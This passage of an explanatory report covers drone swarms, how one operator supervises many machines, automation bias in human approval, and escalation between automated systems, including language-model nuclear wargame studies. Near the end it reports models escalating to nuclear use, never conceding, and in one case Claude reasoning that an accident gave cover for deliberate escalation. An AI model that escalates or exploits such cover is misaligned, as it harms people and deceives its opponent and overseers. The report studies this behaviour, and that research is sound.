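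That last detail is hard to assess because the company did not say how long the interruptions lasted. Drones that keep following their last instructions will hold a formation for a few seconds even if they cannot coordinate without a link. A longer interruption during which the attackers turned would test that ability, because the isolated drones would have to respond to something their last instructions did not cover. The published accounts also omit how many drones each side flew, how many attackers got through, and whether the defenders knew the attackers' manoeuvres beforehand.

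### Claims about China

Claims about Chinese swarms are the least certain. The Wall Street Journal lists China among the countries pursuing the technology, alongside the United States, France, Russia and South Korea, but analysts told the newspaper that they knew of no regular use in combat before the Ukrainian operations. Bates and Quick write that researchers, especially in China, are starting to apply the methods that keep large data centres synchronised to machines linked by radio. They also imply that a competitor has developed a true swarm or will, but they name no system, and the suggestion fits poorly with their statement that they have seen no true swarm anywhere.

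Zhejiang University flew ten drones through a bamboo forest. The flight shows that Chinese engineers can make small drones coordinate in difficult surroundings, but it does not show that the Chinese armed forces have such a system in service.

### Which of these are swarms

As with a scripted light show, the quickest way to tell these cases apart is to ask what happens when one machine drops out. Suppose three drones search for the hiker using a ranked list of three areas. The first drone takes the top area, the second takes the next and the third takes the last, so they don't duplicate work. But if the first crashes, nobody searches the best area. A group that only avoids duplication in this way is a deconflicted salvo, while the members of a swarm would notice the loss and divide up the work again.

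The Straits Times reports that Britain's Brimstone missiles, in service for more than 20 years, attack targets in order of importance, with the first missile taking the most important target, the second the next, and so on. By that description, they are a deconflicted salvo. Russia's V2U drones coordinate more than this if each one really does take over when the one ahead misses, but a fixed queue leaves little room to divide the work differently.

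If their developers' accounts are right, Perdix, OFFSET and Swarmer's more automatic method all qualify as swarms. The later Golden Horde tests also qualify, though the bombs had less freedom because they could only pick from approved plays. CARI probably qualifies too. The British test bed is meant to qualify, since the Army defines swarms as groups of robots "commanded as collaborative groups", but the published description does not show how much the eight aircraft decide among themselves. Israel's drones can't be classified with confidence because the same information is missing.

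Pasika and the Ukrainian cargo system are better described as operator-led groups, as is Swarmer's other method, in which pilots take over for the attack. Such groups can still save work and are often easier to control.

Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, applies a stricter standard. He told the Journal that the Ukrainian operations fall short of a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones moving together and reacting autonomously, but that even a small amount of autonomous teamwork would be impressive. A minimum size seems unhelpful, since three drones that reassign tasks among themselves demonstrate coordination that three hundred on fixed routes do not. Size affects what a swarm can do, but evidence of size should be judged separately from evidence of coordination.

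The label "swarm" is least justified where the only evidence is a large number of drones. Veselov calls it one of the most overused words of the war and gives Russia's mass attacks with Shahed drones as an example. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but the number of drones doesn't show whether they coordinated.

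### Swarm Forge and the planned drone command

The Pentagon is spending money and reorganising in the expectation that these systems will improve. Its Swarm Forge programme, which began in 2026, brings companies and military operators together to test autonomous systems and move promising ones into use quickly. In January it released a video of several drones hitting targets in quick succession with Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion. The operator selects a target and the software handles the rest of the attack. Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, says that the drones attack in order of priority and that another automatically takes over if one is lost. That would make Nemyx more than a deconflicted salvo, but a short promotional video cannot show how reliably the takeover works.

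The programme's second large event, Crucible 2, was due to be held in Florida in late June. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reported that a record 133 companies had applied and the Pentagon had picked 25. Some would demonstrate their systems and others would only observe, but all 25 would receive contracts to continue. The Pentagon awarded these places before the event could produce any results, so a place in Swarm Forge is a sign of its interest in a company.

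The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026, is a larger commitment. It would bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability. Under the memo, planners were to send the armed services instructions on robotics careers by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of the year and nominate a commander by 7 January.

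The timetable depends partly on Congress, because a new command like this needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has if no law arrives in time, but that might produce a weaker command than the one Hegseth announced. "Initial operational capability" would mean only that the headquarters can begin its work. The command's mission in the memo is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should lose more money than the United States spends. A force could meet both aims with cheap drones that never coordinate, so the deadline does not show when swarms will be ready.

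### Labour, time and scale

The strongest evidence is for saved labour, though it comes mostly from users and developers. The Ukrainian officer said that a mission with Swarmer's software takes three people (a planner, a drone operator and a navigator) instead of nine. For a group of three drones, that cuts the crew from three people per drone to one. If the same crew could run eight drones, the ratio would fall below 0.4, but the officer gave the crew size only for the smaller missions.

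His count also appears to leave out the people who prepare and repair the drones. According to The Straits Times, even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, and software that coordinates flights can't do repairs. DARPA's experiment included a partial remedy, a carrier from Sentien Robotics that could launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones automatically. Swarm software also makes each drone more expensive, which matters to a country that produced over 1.5 million drones in a year and loses them quickly.

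Much of the labour saving may be possible without a swarm. In the Ukrainian cargo system, one person supervises a whole group of drones, although the drones apparently do not coordinate with each other. The operator has to fly each drone manually at the end of its trip, which limits the number of deliveries. If this takes three minutes per drone, one operator can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many drones are in the air. Staggered take-offs help because the drones then arrive one at a time. Coordination between the drones would raise this limit only if it let them complete the last stretch without the operator.

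Swarms plausibly save time, but the saving has not been measured. Samosud's account of Pasika suggests that drones save time by already being in the air near where the enemy will appear. This shortens the flight, as it did in the search for the hiker, and would do so even if the drones never communicated with each other. In Gaza, the army moved authority to a lower level at the same time as it introduced the drones, so either change could account for any time saved. To measure what coordination itself adds, a force would have to give the same crews the same task with the software's coordination on and off, and record when a sensor first detected something, when a person approved a response and when a machine arrived.

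The largest groups have flown in trials, and those used in combat have been far smaller. Perdix flew 103 drones in 2016 and OFFSET used more than 300 machines in 2021, while Swarmer's groups in combat have had between three and eight. The British test bed, ten years after Perdix, has only eight aircraft. Staying in formation over a desert range is much easier than sharing out useful tasks under jamming, and an army that is learning to use a system has good reason to begin with a few drones, so the smaller numbers need not mean that progress has stopped. Still, a demonstration with hundreds of drones is a poor guide to what soldiers can expect.

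The number of missions is also small. One unit, an early user, flew a hundred missions with three drones each, for a total of 300 flights. If a hundred other units had each done as much, the total would be about 30,000 flights, equal to 2% of the drones Ukraine built in a year. Swarmer said in 2025 that it was preparing a test with more than 100 drones. The test would be most useful if the company published how many drones were still exchanging tasks at the end.

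## How one person supervises many machines

Swarm software saves labour only if one person can look after more machines than before. The number of machines one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out. Sycara (2016) treats it as a measure for robots that operate independently of one another, and engineers can estimate it from two times. The neglect time is how long a robot keeps working well enough without attention, and the interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it:

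fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone searching for a missing hiker works well by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can supervise 120/15 + 1 = 9 drones, a number called the fan-out. While the first drone works alone, the operator has just enough time to attend to the other eight before returning to it.

### Waiting and lost awareness

The formula assumes that the drones need help one at a time, but several may need it at once. If both times vary at random around the same averages, following the exponential distribution often assumed in queueing theory, a drone in the group of nine waits an average of 28 seconds for the operator. On average, 6.6 drones are working, compared with eight if they take turns, even though the operator is idle 17% of the time.

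Operators also lose track of what each drone was doing. If they need ten seconds to work this out before they can help, the interaction time rises from 15 to 25 seconds, and the fan-out drops from 9 to 5.8.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of robots one person can manage varies widely with the task, the controls and the behaviour of the swarm. It also depends on how well the robots have to perform, since an operator who accepts a less thorough search can leave each drone alone for longer. More autonomy also lengthens this "neglect time", but *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) points out that a highly autonomous robot gains less from a person's attention.

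An operator can avoid the formula's limit by giving orders to the whole group. One 15-second order can send 100 drones to the east side of the valley as easily as nine. A map that shows only how thoroughly the group has searched each area is easier to read than 100 moving symbols, but it leaves out individual robots, which Hunt and colleagues note operators often still need to see, for example to diagnose a fault. If each of 100 drones has one problem an hour that takes a minute to solve, the operator faces 100 minutes of work every hour. The attention each drone needs then limits how many one person can supervise, however short the group orders are.

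The size of a swarm also changes as drones fail or leave to recharge. Hunt and colleagues had 34 people watch seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, viewers tended to report the same or higher workload after it fell by two, and the same or lower workload after small increases. These effects faded when the number changed by eight or more, but viewers then named the colour less accurately after increases and more accurately after decreases.

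If ten drones have to leave a search, the operator may find it easier if they all leave at once instead of two at a time. The evidence for this is modest, because the differences were small and the viewers only had to watch. Software can detect that a drone has vanished, so a real operator would spend more time giving orders and solving unfamiliar problems.

### Ways to steer a swarm

The controls determine how much detail an operator gives up. The table shows five ways to steer the drones in the search for the hiker.

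| Method | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Search the east side before dark" | The software's choice of details may surprise the operator |
| Named play | "Photograph every side of the hut" | The operator has to know the plays and their settings |
| Leader | The operator flies one drone up a gully and the others follow | The leader's mistakes spread to the group |
| Boundary | The operator closes the area near a cliff | It limits where drones go but does not tell them what to do |
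| Changed parameter | The operator widens the spacing from 50 metres to 80 | It adjusts only what the swarm is already doing |

*Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, by Li, Nam and colleagues, uses a simpler classification from a survey by Kolling, Walker and colleagues, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*. A person can change the settings of the rule the robots are following, switch them to another rule, or alter their surroundings, for instance by herding them with other robots that the person controls directly. Changing a setting works quickly but offers few options, while altering the surroundings is more flexible but slower. Switching rules is quick and flexible, but people find it difficult because they struggle to recognise the swarm's state and predict how it will respond.

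An operator can also choose whether to broadcast an order to every robot or give it to a few that pass it on. According to Li and colleagues, such choices can change how quickly a swarm settles into the new behaviour by a factor of up to 1,000. An order from a leader drone at one end of a long line is delayed in the same way as a sighting, because it has to travel from neighbour to neighbour.

Named plays work like a sports team's plays, but *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (2016) warns that they require a precision that can burden a commander. They also differ from mission command, which many Western armed forces use to direct soldiers. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out the rest. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach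 to robots. It argues that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who manages every detail.

Mission command fits goal-based steering well, and nobody can micromanage 100 drones. But it depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves give a mixed answer on whether machines can meet several of its principles. A subordinate who finds an order unclear can ask what the commander wants, but a drone may act on its own interpretation unless its designers have made it check.

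### When it is better to wait

An order sent to the whole swarm can disturb all of it. The robots need time to settle after each order, so a correct order that arrives too early can make the outcome worse. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". Fan-out is based on the opposite assumption, that a robot's performance only declines while nobody attends to it.

Suppose the search leader orders three drones to fly north together and then to spread out. Because of compass errors, one heads 20 degrees too far left, one flies straight and one heads 20 degrees too far right. While they are close together, they compare headings every two seconds, and each comparison halves the errors. Once they spread out, they lose contact and keep whatever headings they have.

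If the leader orders the drones to spread out after one comparison, the outer ones are still 10 degrees off and will miss their intended lines by about 170 metres after a kilometre. After three comparisons, which take four seconds longer, they are 2.5 degrees off and miss by about 44 metres. Waiting another minute would improve accuracy little and use up battery charge, so the leader does best to give the order after a few comparisons.

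*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines neglect benevolence mathematically, proves that it occurs in a class of linear systems, and provides an algorithm for calculating the best moment to give an order.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), shows what happens when people have to wait. In it, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre area to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so the robots had to stay together. Each robot misread the ordered heading, often by tens of degrees, then averaged its heading with those of its neighbours.

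In two of the three conditions, orders took ten seconds to reach the robots, and information about the robots took another ten to come back. In one of these two, the screen also showed where each robot would probably be when an order took effect. Walker and colleagues measured how well connected the swarm was with λ₂, which also determines how quickly robots reach agreement by averaging.

| Condition | Orders given | Connectivity (λ₂) | Targets found |
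|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay, with predicted positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people gave fewer orders and the swarm held together better, which supports the idea that a swarm benefits from time to settle. But they found fewer targets, so the experiment does not show that waiting improves a search. The predicted positions recovered most of the loss. The remaining difference from the no-delay condition was not statistically significant, though a study of 21 people could easily miss a small difference.

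*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn to intervene at close to the best time, and that displays showing how far the robots agree can help them. Li and colleagues report that people almost always intervene too early. A simple indicator that the swarm has settled might therefore be more useful than a detailed view of every robot. Waiting for the swarm to settle should not delay a safety order, however. The crew of an approaching helicopter cannot wait for the drones to agree on a heading, and a recall may already be slow to reach drones that have lost contact.

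### One commander, about a hundred robots

The most detailed evidence about one person supervising a large swarm comes from the last OFFSET exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that, according to earlier theories and experiments, workload rose and performance often fell as the number of ground robots increased. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" to the question in its title.

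In one study, two people took turns commanding the Raytheon team's swarm. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the exercise area as a model on a sand table. Most orders were named plays, such as inspecting the outside of a building. A central program, the dispatcher, assigned the vehicles unless the commander picked them individually. The team also wrote mission plans beforehand, and the commander could start them in phases.

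Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, as well as the noise in the room. Neural networks converted these readings into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. Adams and colleagues added an estimate of visual workload from an existing model and combined the five estimates into a score from 0 to 100. They counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload, and calculated a new score every five seconds.

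Of 12,181 usable workload scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. None showed underload, and the average score was about 47. The commanders could therefore usually cope, but the overload came in bursts, the longest of which lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

One burst came on the day visitors watched the exercise, when 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. Drones often blocked one another's paths after take-off, and commanders normally gave them time to sort this out. With visitors watching, the commander intervened earlier to get the swarm moving. The extra orders raised the commander's workload, which is consistent with neglect benevolence, although stress probably contributed too.

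The four-minute overload came the next day, while the commander was trying to give orders to simulated vehicles. The radio network kept failing, and the team had to restart its software. The other commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher's choice of vehicles. Once, real and simulated drones were mixed in the same list, and the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety staff. Group orders kept the workload low while automatic assignment worked, but when it did not, the commander had to deal with machines one at a time.

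The 3.1% figure is less precise than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used a model's average for visual workload, which was probably one of the heaviest parts of the job. Their neural networks came from a study of people supervising a single remotely piloted aircraft. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, so the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress seems to have inflated physical workload scores. Some of these problems could have led to underestimates of overload and others to overestimates.

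The two commanders were also unusually well prepared, since both had helped develop the system and used its controls for three to eight hours a week. A soldier with only a short training course might have more trouble. A person with a normal workload score could keep up but may still have missed some mistakes.

The Fort Campbell study supports the claim that one person can give the orders for about 100 robots, but not that one person can run the whole operation. On the main days, the team had between 81 and 93 real vehicles available and added at least 30 simulated ones, but they were not all active at once. Other people prepared the vehicles, changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and watched for danger. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another swarm built to OFFSET's objectives, whose team settled on five human roles. One was a "swarm health engineer", who monitored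 the network and the condition of individual robots, and so handled much of the detail that the operator does not see when giving group orders.

### Orders in plain language

The Pentagon wants one operator to command vehicles not designed to work together. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the US Navy launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, which offers up to $100 million in awards. *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the software should work with any type of vehicle and turn spoken, written or touch-based orders into coordinated actions. The rounds get harder, and competitors who fail to complete one drop out.

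Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group at the time, said that commanders should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want in plain language. They would still be steering by goals, but with words instead of menus. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, evaluators test each entry live and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload and can handle different vehicles. The Pentagon plans to publish the results when the competition ends, and none were available in November 2026. The results will be most useful if they include how often the software misunderstood an order, because an operator can have a light workload while the vehicles do the wrong thing.

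*CommandSwarm* (2026) shows how such software can work on a small scale. A filter first rejects orders that are unsafe or unrelated to the swarm. A language model then converts the operator's words into a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions, using only behaviours from an approved list. Before the robots move, another program rejects any tree that is badly formed or contains an unlisted behaviour. The system can also log each order, the resulting tree and what happened next, which helps people investigate mistakes.

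These checks cannot catch a plan that uses approved behaviours in the wrong place. If the search leader says "keep the drones off the ridge", the software might forbid them to land there or forbid them to fly over it, and either version would pass. Showing the forbidden area on a map before the drones move would take a few seconds and reveal the misunderstanding. *CommandSwarm* is meant for research and controlled settings, and its developers recommend more safeguards for real use, including an emergency stop, virtual fences and a person's approval for sensitive tasks.

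### Human approval as a safeguard

Approval protects against mistakes only if the person has time to find them. Suppose the search software makes 25 proposals in ten minutes. One reviewer has at most 24 seconds for each. If a proper check takes a minute, the reviewer can check ten and must either leave the other 15 waiting or approve them unchecked. If five of the 25 proposals are wrong and the mistakes are spread evenly, even perfect checks will catch only two on average, and a reviewer who approves the rest unchecked will approve the other three mistakes.

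The team would need three reviewers to keep up, which uses up some of the labour the software was meant to save. If software instead decides which proposals need a careful check, the most dangerous mistakes may be those it rates as safe.

People tend to rely too much on a machine's advice, so extra time does not guarantee a better check. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. It can cause errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows bad advice despite evidence against it.

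In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both kinds of error in a simple flight simulation. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event, they were more likely to miss it than participants who had only the instruments. When the computer gave wrong advice, many followed it even though completely reliable instruments contradicted it.

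The same researchers later tested several remedies. Participants made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two people working together made these errors as often as one person alone. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than expected, unless the two reviewers work independently.

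In a military-themed test that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, about 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make a reviewer overconfident. But the participants were members of the public who faced no risk, so trained crews might behave differently.

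People can also underuse software. Li and colleagues asked 21 people to plan routes for ten simulated robots by choosing a series of behaviours and how long each should last. Eleven could ask software to find the best behaviours for the durations they had chosen. They used it for only a quarter of their plans, and their routes were not significantly shorter overall. The software took up to eight seconds to answer and sometimes seemed to ignore an obvious obstacle. Frequent users found shorter routes, but they may have been better at the task. Telling reviewers to distrust software is therefore a poor remedy for automation bias, since they may also reject its good advice.

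*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how the display shows uncertainty, whether they can contest and override a proposal, and how their organisation judges their decisions. A person's presence alone is not enough. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the last condition fits the finding that accountability reduces errors. A reviewer whose superiors count only approvals per hour has little reason to spend a minute on a doubtful case. In the search for the hiker, a useful screen would show the original image and its age next to the proposal, and make rejecting the proposal as easy as approving it.

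Armed forces can measure how well human approval works by planting known mistakes in the machines' proposals during exercises. A 90% approval rate alone is little evidence of carelessness, because careful reviewers would also approve 90% if that many proposals were sound. But if reviewers approve 12 of 20 planted mistakes, they catch only 40% of them. Commanders could repeat the test with fewer proposals per hour until reviewers catch most of the mistakes. Where every action needs approval, that hourly rate may limit one person to far fewer machines than the controls would allow.

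## When opposed automated systems react to each other

Exercises can show how well people supervise their own machines, but not what happens when an opponent's machines respond. Two automated systems can each work exactly as their designers intended and still escalate a clash far beyond what either side wanted.

### Growth by a fifth

Suppose two sides each program their systems to answer an attack with 1.2 times its force. Either side could defend this rule as moderate, since it adds only a little force to discourage another attack. But each answer is a new attack, which the other side's systems then answer. Force passes ten times its first level after 13 answers, because 1.2¹³ is about 10.7. This takes 130 minutes if each answer takes ten minutes, but only 130 seconds if each takes ten seconds.

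Faster machines go through the same steps in less time, so more of them happen before people can react. If commanders need five minutes to notice the pattern, understand it and order a halt, they can stop the slow version before the first answer. In the fast version, 30 exchanges happen in those five minutes, and the rule would require 237 times the original force. Real forces would run out of weapons long before that, so the order to halt would probably reach systems that had already fired everything their instructions allowed.

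Two automated systems can escalate a clash even if neither follows an aggressive rule. Both could aim to answer with equal force but overestimate each attack by a fifth, for example because their sensors count decoys as weapons. Each side's response multiplies the force it meets by some factor, and the clash grows if the product of the two factors is above 1. If side A answers with 1.5 times the force it meets and side B with 0.6 times, each pair of responses multiplies the force by 0.9, and the clash dies down. If B raises its factor to 0.7, the product is 1.05 and the clash grows, although A has changed nothing and B still answers with less force than it receives. A therefore cannot establish that its system is safe by testing it alone, and B is unlikely to share its settings.

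### The flash crash of 2010

Analysts sometimes call a runaway clash of this kind a "flash war", which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists among the feared risks of military AI. The term echoes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the US futures regulator (CFTC) and securities regulator (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

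At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed the contracts for nine minutes, sold aggressively for three, and then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This trading raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster.

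A simplified calculation shows when such a loop keeps growing. If every contract the program sold changed hands 12 times within a minute, the program's share of that extra volume would be 12 × 0.09, or 1.08 contracts. Each contract sold would then lead to the sale of more than one in the next minute, and volume would keep rising. With eight trades per contract, each sale would lead to only 0.72 more, and volume would level off at about 3.6 times what it would have been without the program. As in the clash between A and B, neither party alone controls the product that determines the outcome.

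The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues examined individual transactions in this futures market and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. They and the other short-term traders who normally buy from sellers and resell to buyers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, so they could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

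By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, as it does automatically when a cascade of orders would push the price outside a preset range, in this case six index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction to find a price. Prices then stabilised, and by 3:08 they had almost returned to their earlier level.

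The five-second pause helped, although it did not switch off the program that had started the crash. During the pause, some of the selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The company's program kept selling until 2:51, after prices had begun to rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But one event cannot show how prices would have moved without the pause. The pause also covered only one market, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

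An armed clash lacks most of what made the pause work. All trades in these contracts went through one exchange, which could refuse to carry them out and whose rules every trader had accepted. No equivalent authority controls two opposing forces, so a side that wants a pause can only halt its own systems and hope the other side follows. A low price also attracts buyers, who push it back up, whereas losses in a fight tend to provoke retaliation. Military losses such as a sunk ship are also permanent, while a price can recover within the hour.

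### RAND's wargame

RAND ran a wargame on the military version of the problem for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in an East Asian crisis in which China, the United States and its allies had large numbers of autonomous systems. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game move by move.

In the game, China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, a move that bewildered the American side. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. The American side said it would have considered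 attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side escalates a conflict without intending to. The moves in the Sasakawa account suggest that other causes mattered at least as much. The Americans could not interpret a decision made by a machine, and sinking uncrewed craft seemed a minor step because nobody died. Japan and the United States sank the submarine because they had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, so slower machines might not have prevented the first deaths.

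Based on an exploratory wargame, RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines make the decisions and mostly people are exposed. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but they lost the initiative to China. The game assumed equipment in numbers that did not yet exist, and other players might have acted differently. It can help identify ways a crisis could go wrong, but it cannot show how likely any of them is.

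### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis many times if language models play the leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) is an early example. It tested five models, all now obsolete, in three scenarios, with ten runs of each. In each run, one model played all eight invented nations, which chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The researchers scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and averaged the totals across nations.

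No model reduced its escalation score by a statistically significant amount over a simulation, and all of them built up their armed forces. In the scenario that started without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.1–0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm used them in about 7% of its actions. The same crisis could therefore turn out very differently depending on how a developer had trained the model. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

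In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two nuclear powers that resembled the Cold War superpowers. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously, so neither saw the other's move before choosing its own.

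At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but the models may have used them in only a small share of their choices. An average game contained about 31 choices, so if each had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, 96% of games would include it. Still, opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats or strikes, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

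One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline but in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of each scenario because he had written the deadlines into the stories. The result still suggests that tests without a deadline are a poor guide to how a model will behave under one.

Payne also added accidents, which gave each action at the nuclear level a 5–15% chance of becoming more severe. The player responsible was told about the accident, but the opponent saw only the resulting action. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars occurred because an accident escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Players did not always try to repair the damage. In one game, Claude's stated reasoning was that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate escalation.

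The game's rules encouraged some of this behaviour. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding usually meant losing territory. One of the two leaders also had a profile describing him as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident about every finding and that newer versions would soon replace the models. His games show that such spirals can occur between capable models, but the rates would probably change under different rules.

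*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tests single decisions without interaction. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and asked every question five times. When the models had to choose how far to escalate, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

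All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time. A headquarters that got one cautious answer from a model in testing would therefore have weak grounds to expect the same answer in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues used fixed lists of options, which may have left out what a model would otherwise have recommended, and their scenarios did not let an opponent respond.

### How automation could calm a crisis

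Language models play the leaders in these simulations, but Payne writes that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of those decisions. A person can reject a model's advice, and may feel a fear of war that a model lacks. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Lamparth and others in which national-security experts and models played a similar game, a US–China crisis without nuclear options, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. That supports keeping people in charge, but the simulations remain relevant if people choose from options that a model has drafted.

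Automation can also remove reasons to retaliate. When an attack destroys a drone instead of killing a crew, leaders face less pressure to respond and can wait to find out what happened. The RAND game also showed the opposite effect, in which the lack of casualties made the attacks easier to order. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether both sides regard the loss of a machine as minor. If one side sees a drone as expendable and the other sees its loss as an attack on the nation, uncrewed forces make a misunderstanding more likely.

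Purely defensive systems have a clearer advantage. A system that only intercepts incoming missiles does not strike back, so the chain of reactions ends there. In the RAND game, Japan and the United States made their ships' missile defences fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. Such systems can still make serious mistakes, such as shooting down an airliner.

Better information would also help. If the two sides that want to answer with equal force stop overestimating attacks by a fifth, their factor falls from 1.2 to 1 and the clash no longer grows. Faster analysis could show that a supposed salvo was a single missile, or that an opponent's aircraft had turned back, but this helps only if the sides use the time gained to check the facts instead of striking sooner.

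Automation may matter less to nuclear stability than the weapons do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities, meaning a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. This is much less reassuring for a clash between drones, where the first side to fire may destroy most of the other's machines.

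### Brakes, and why a side might release them

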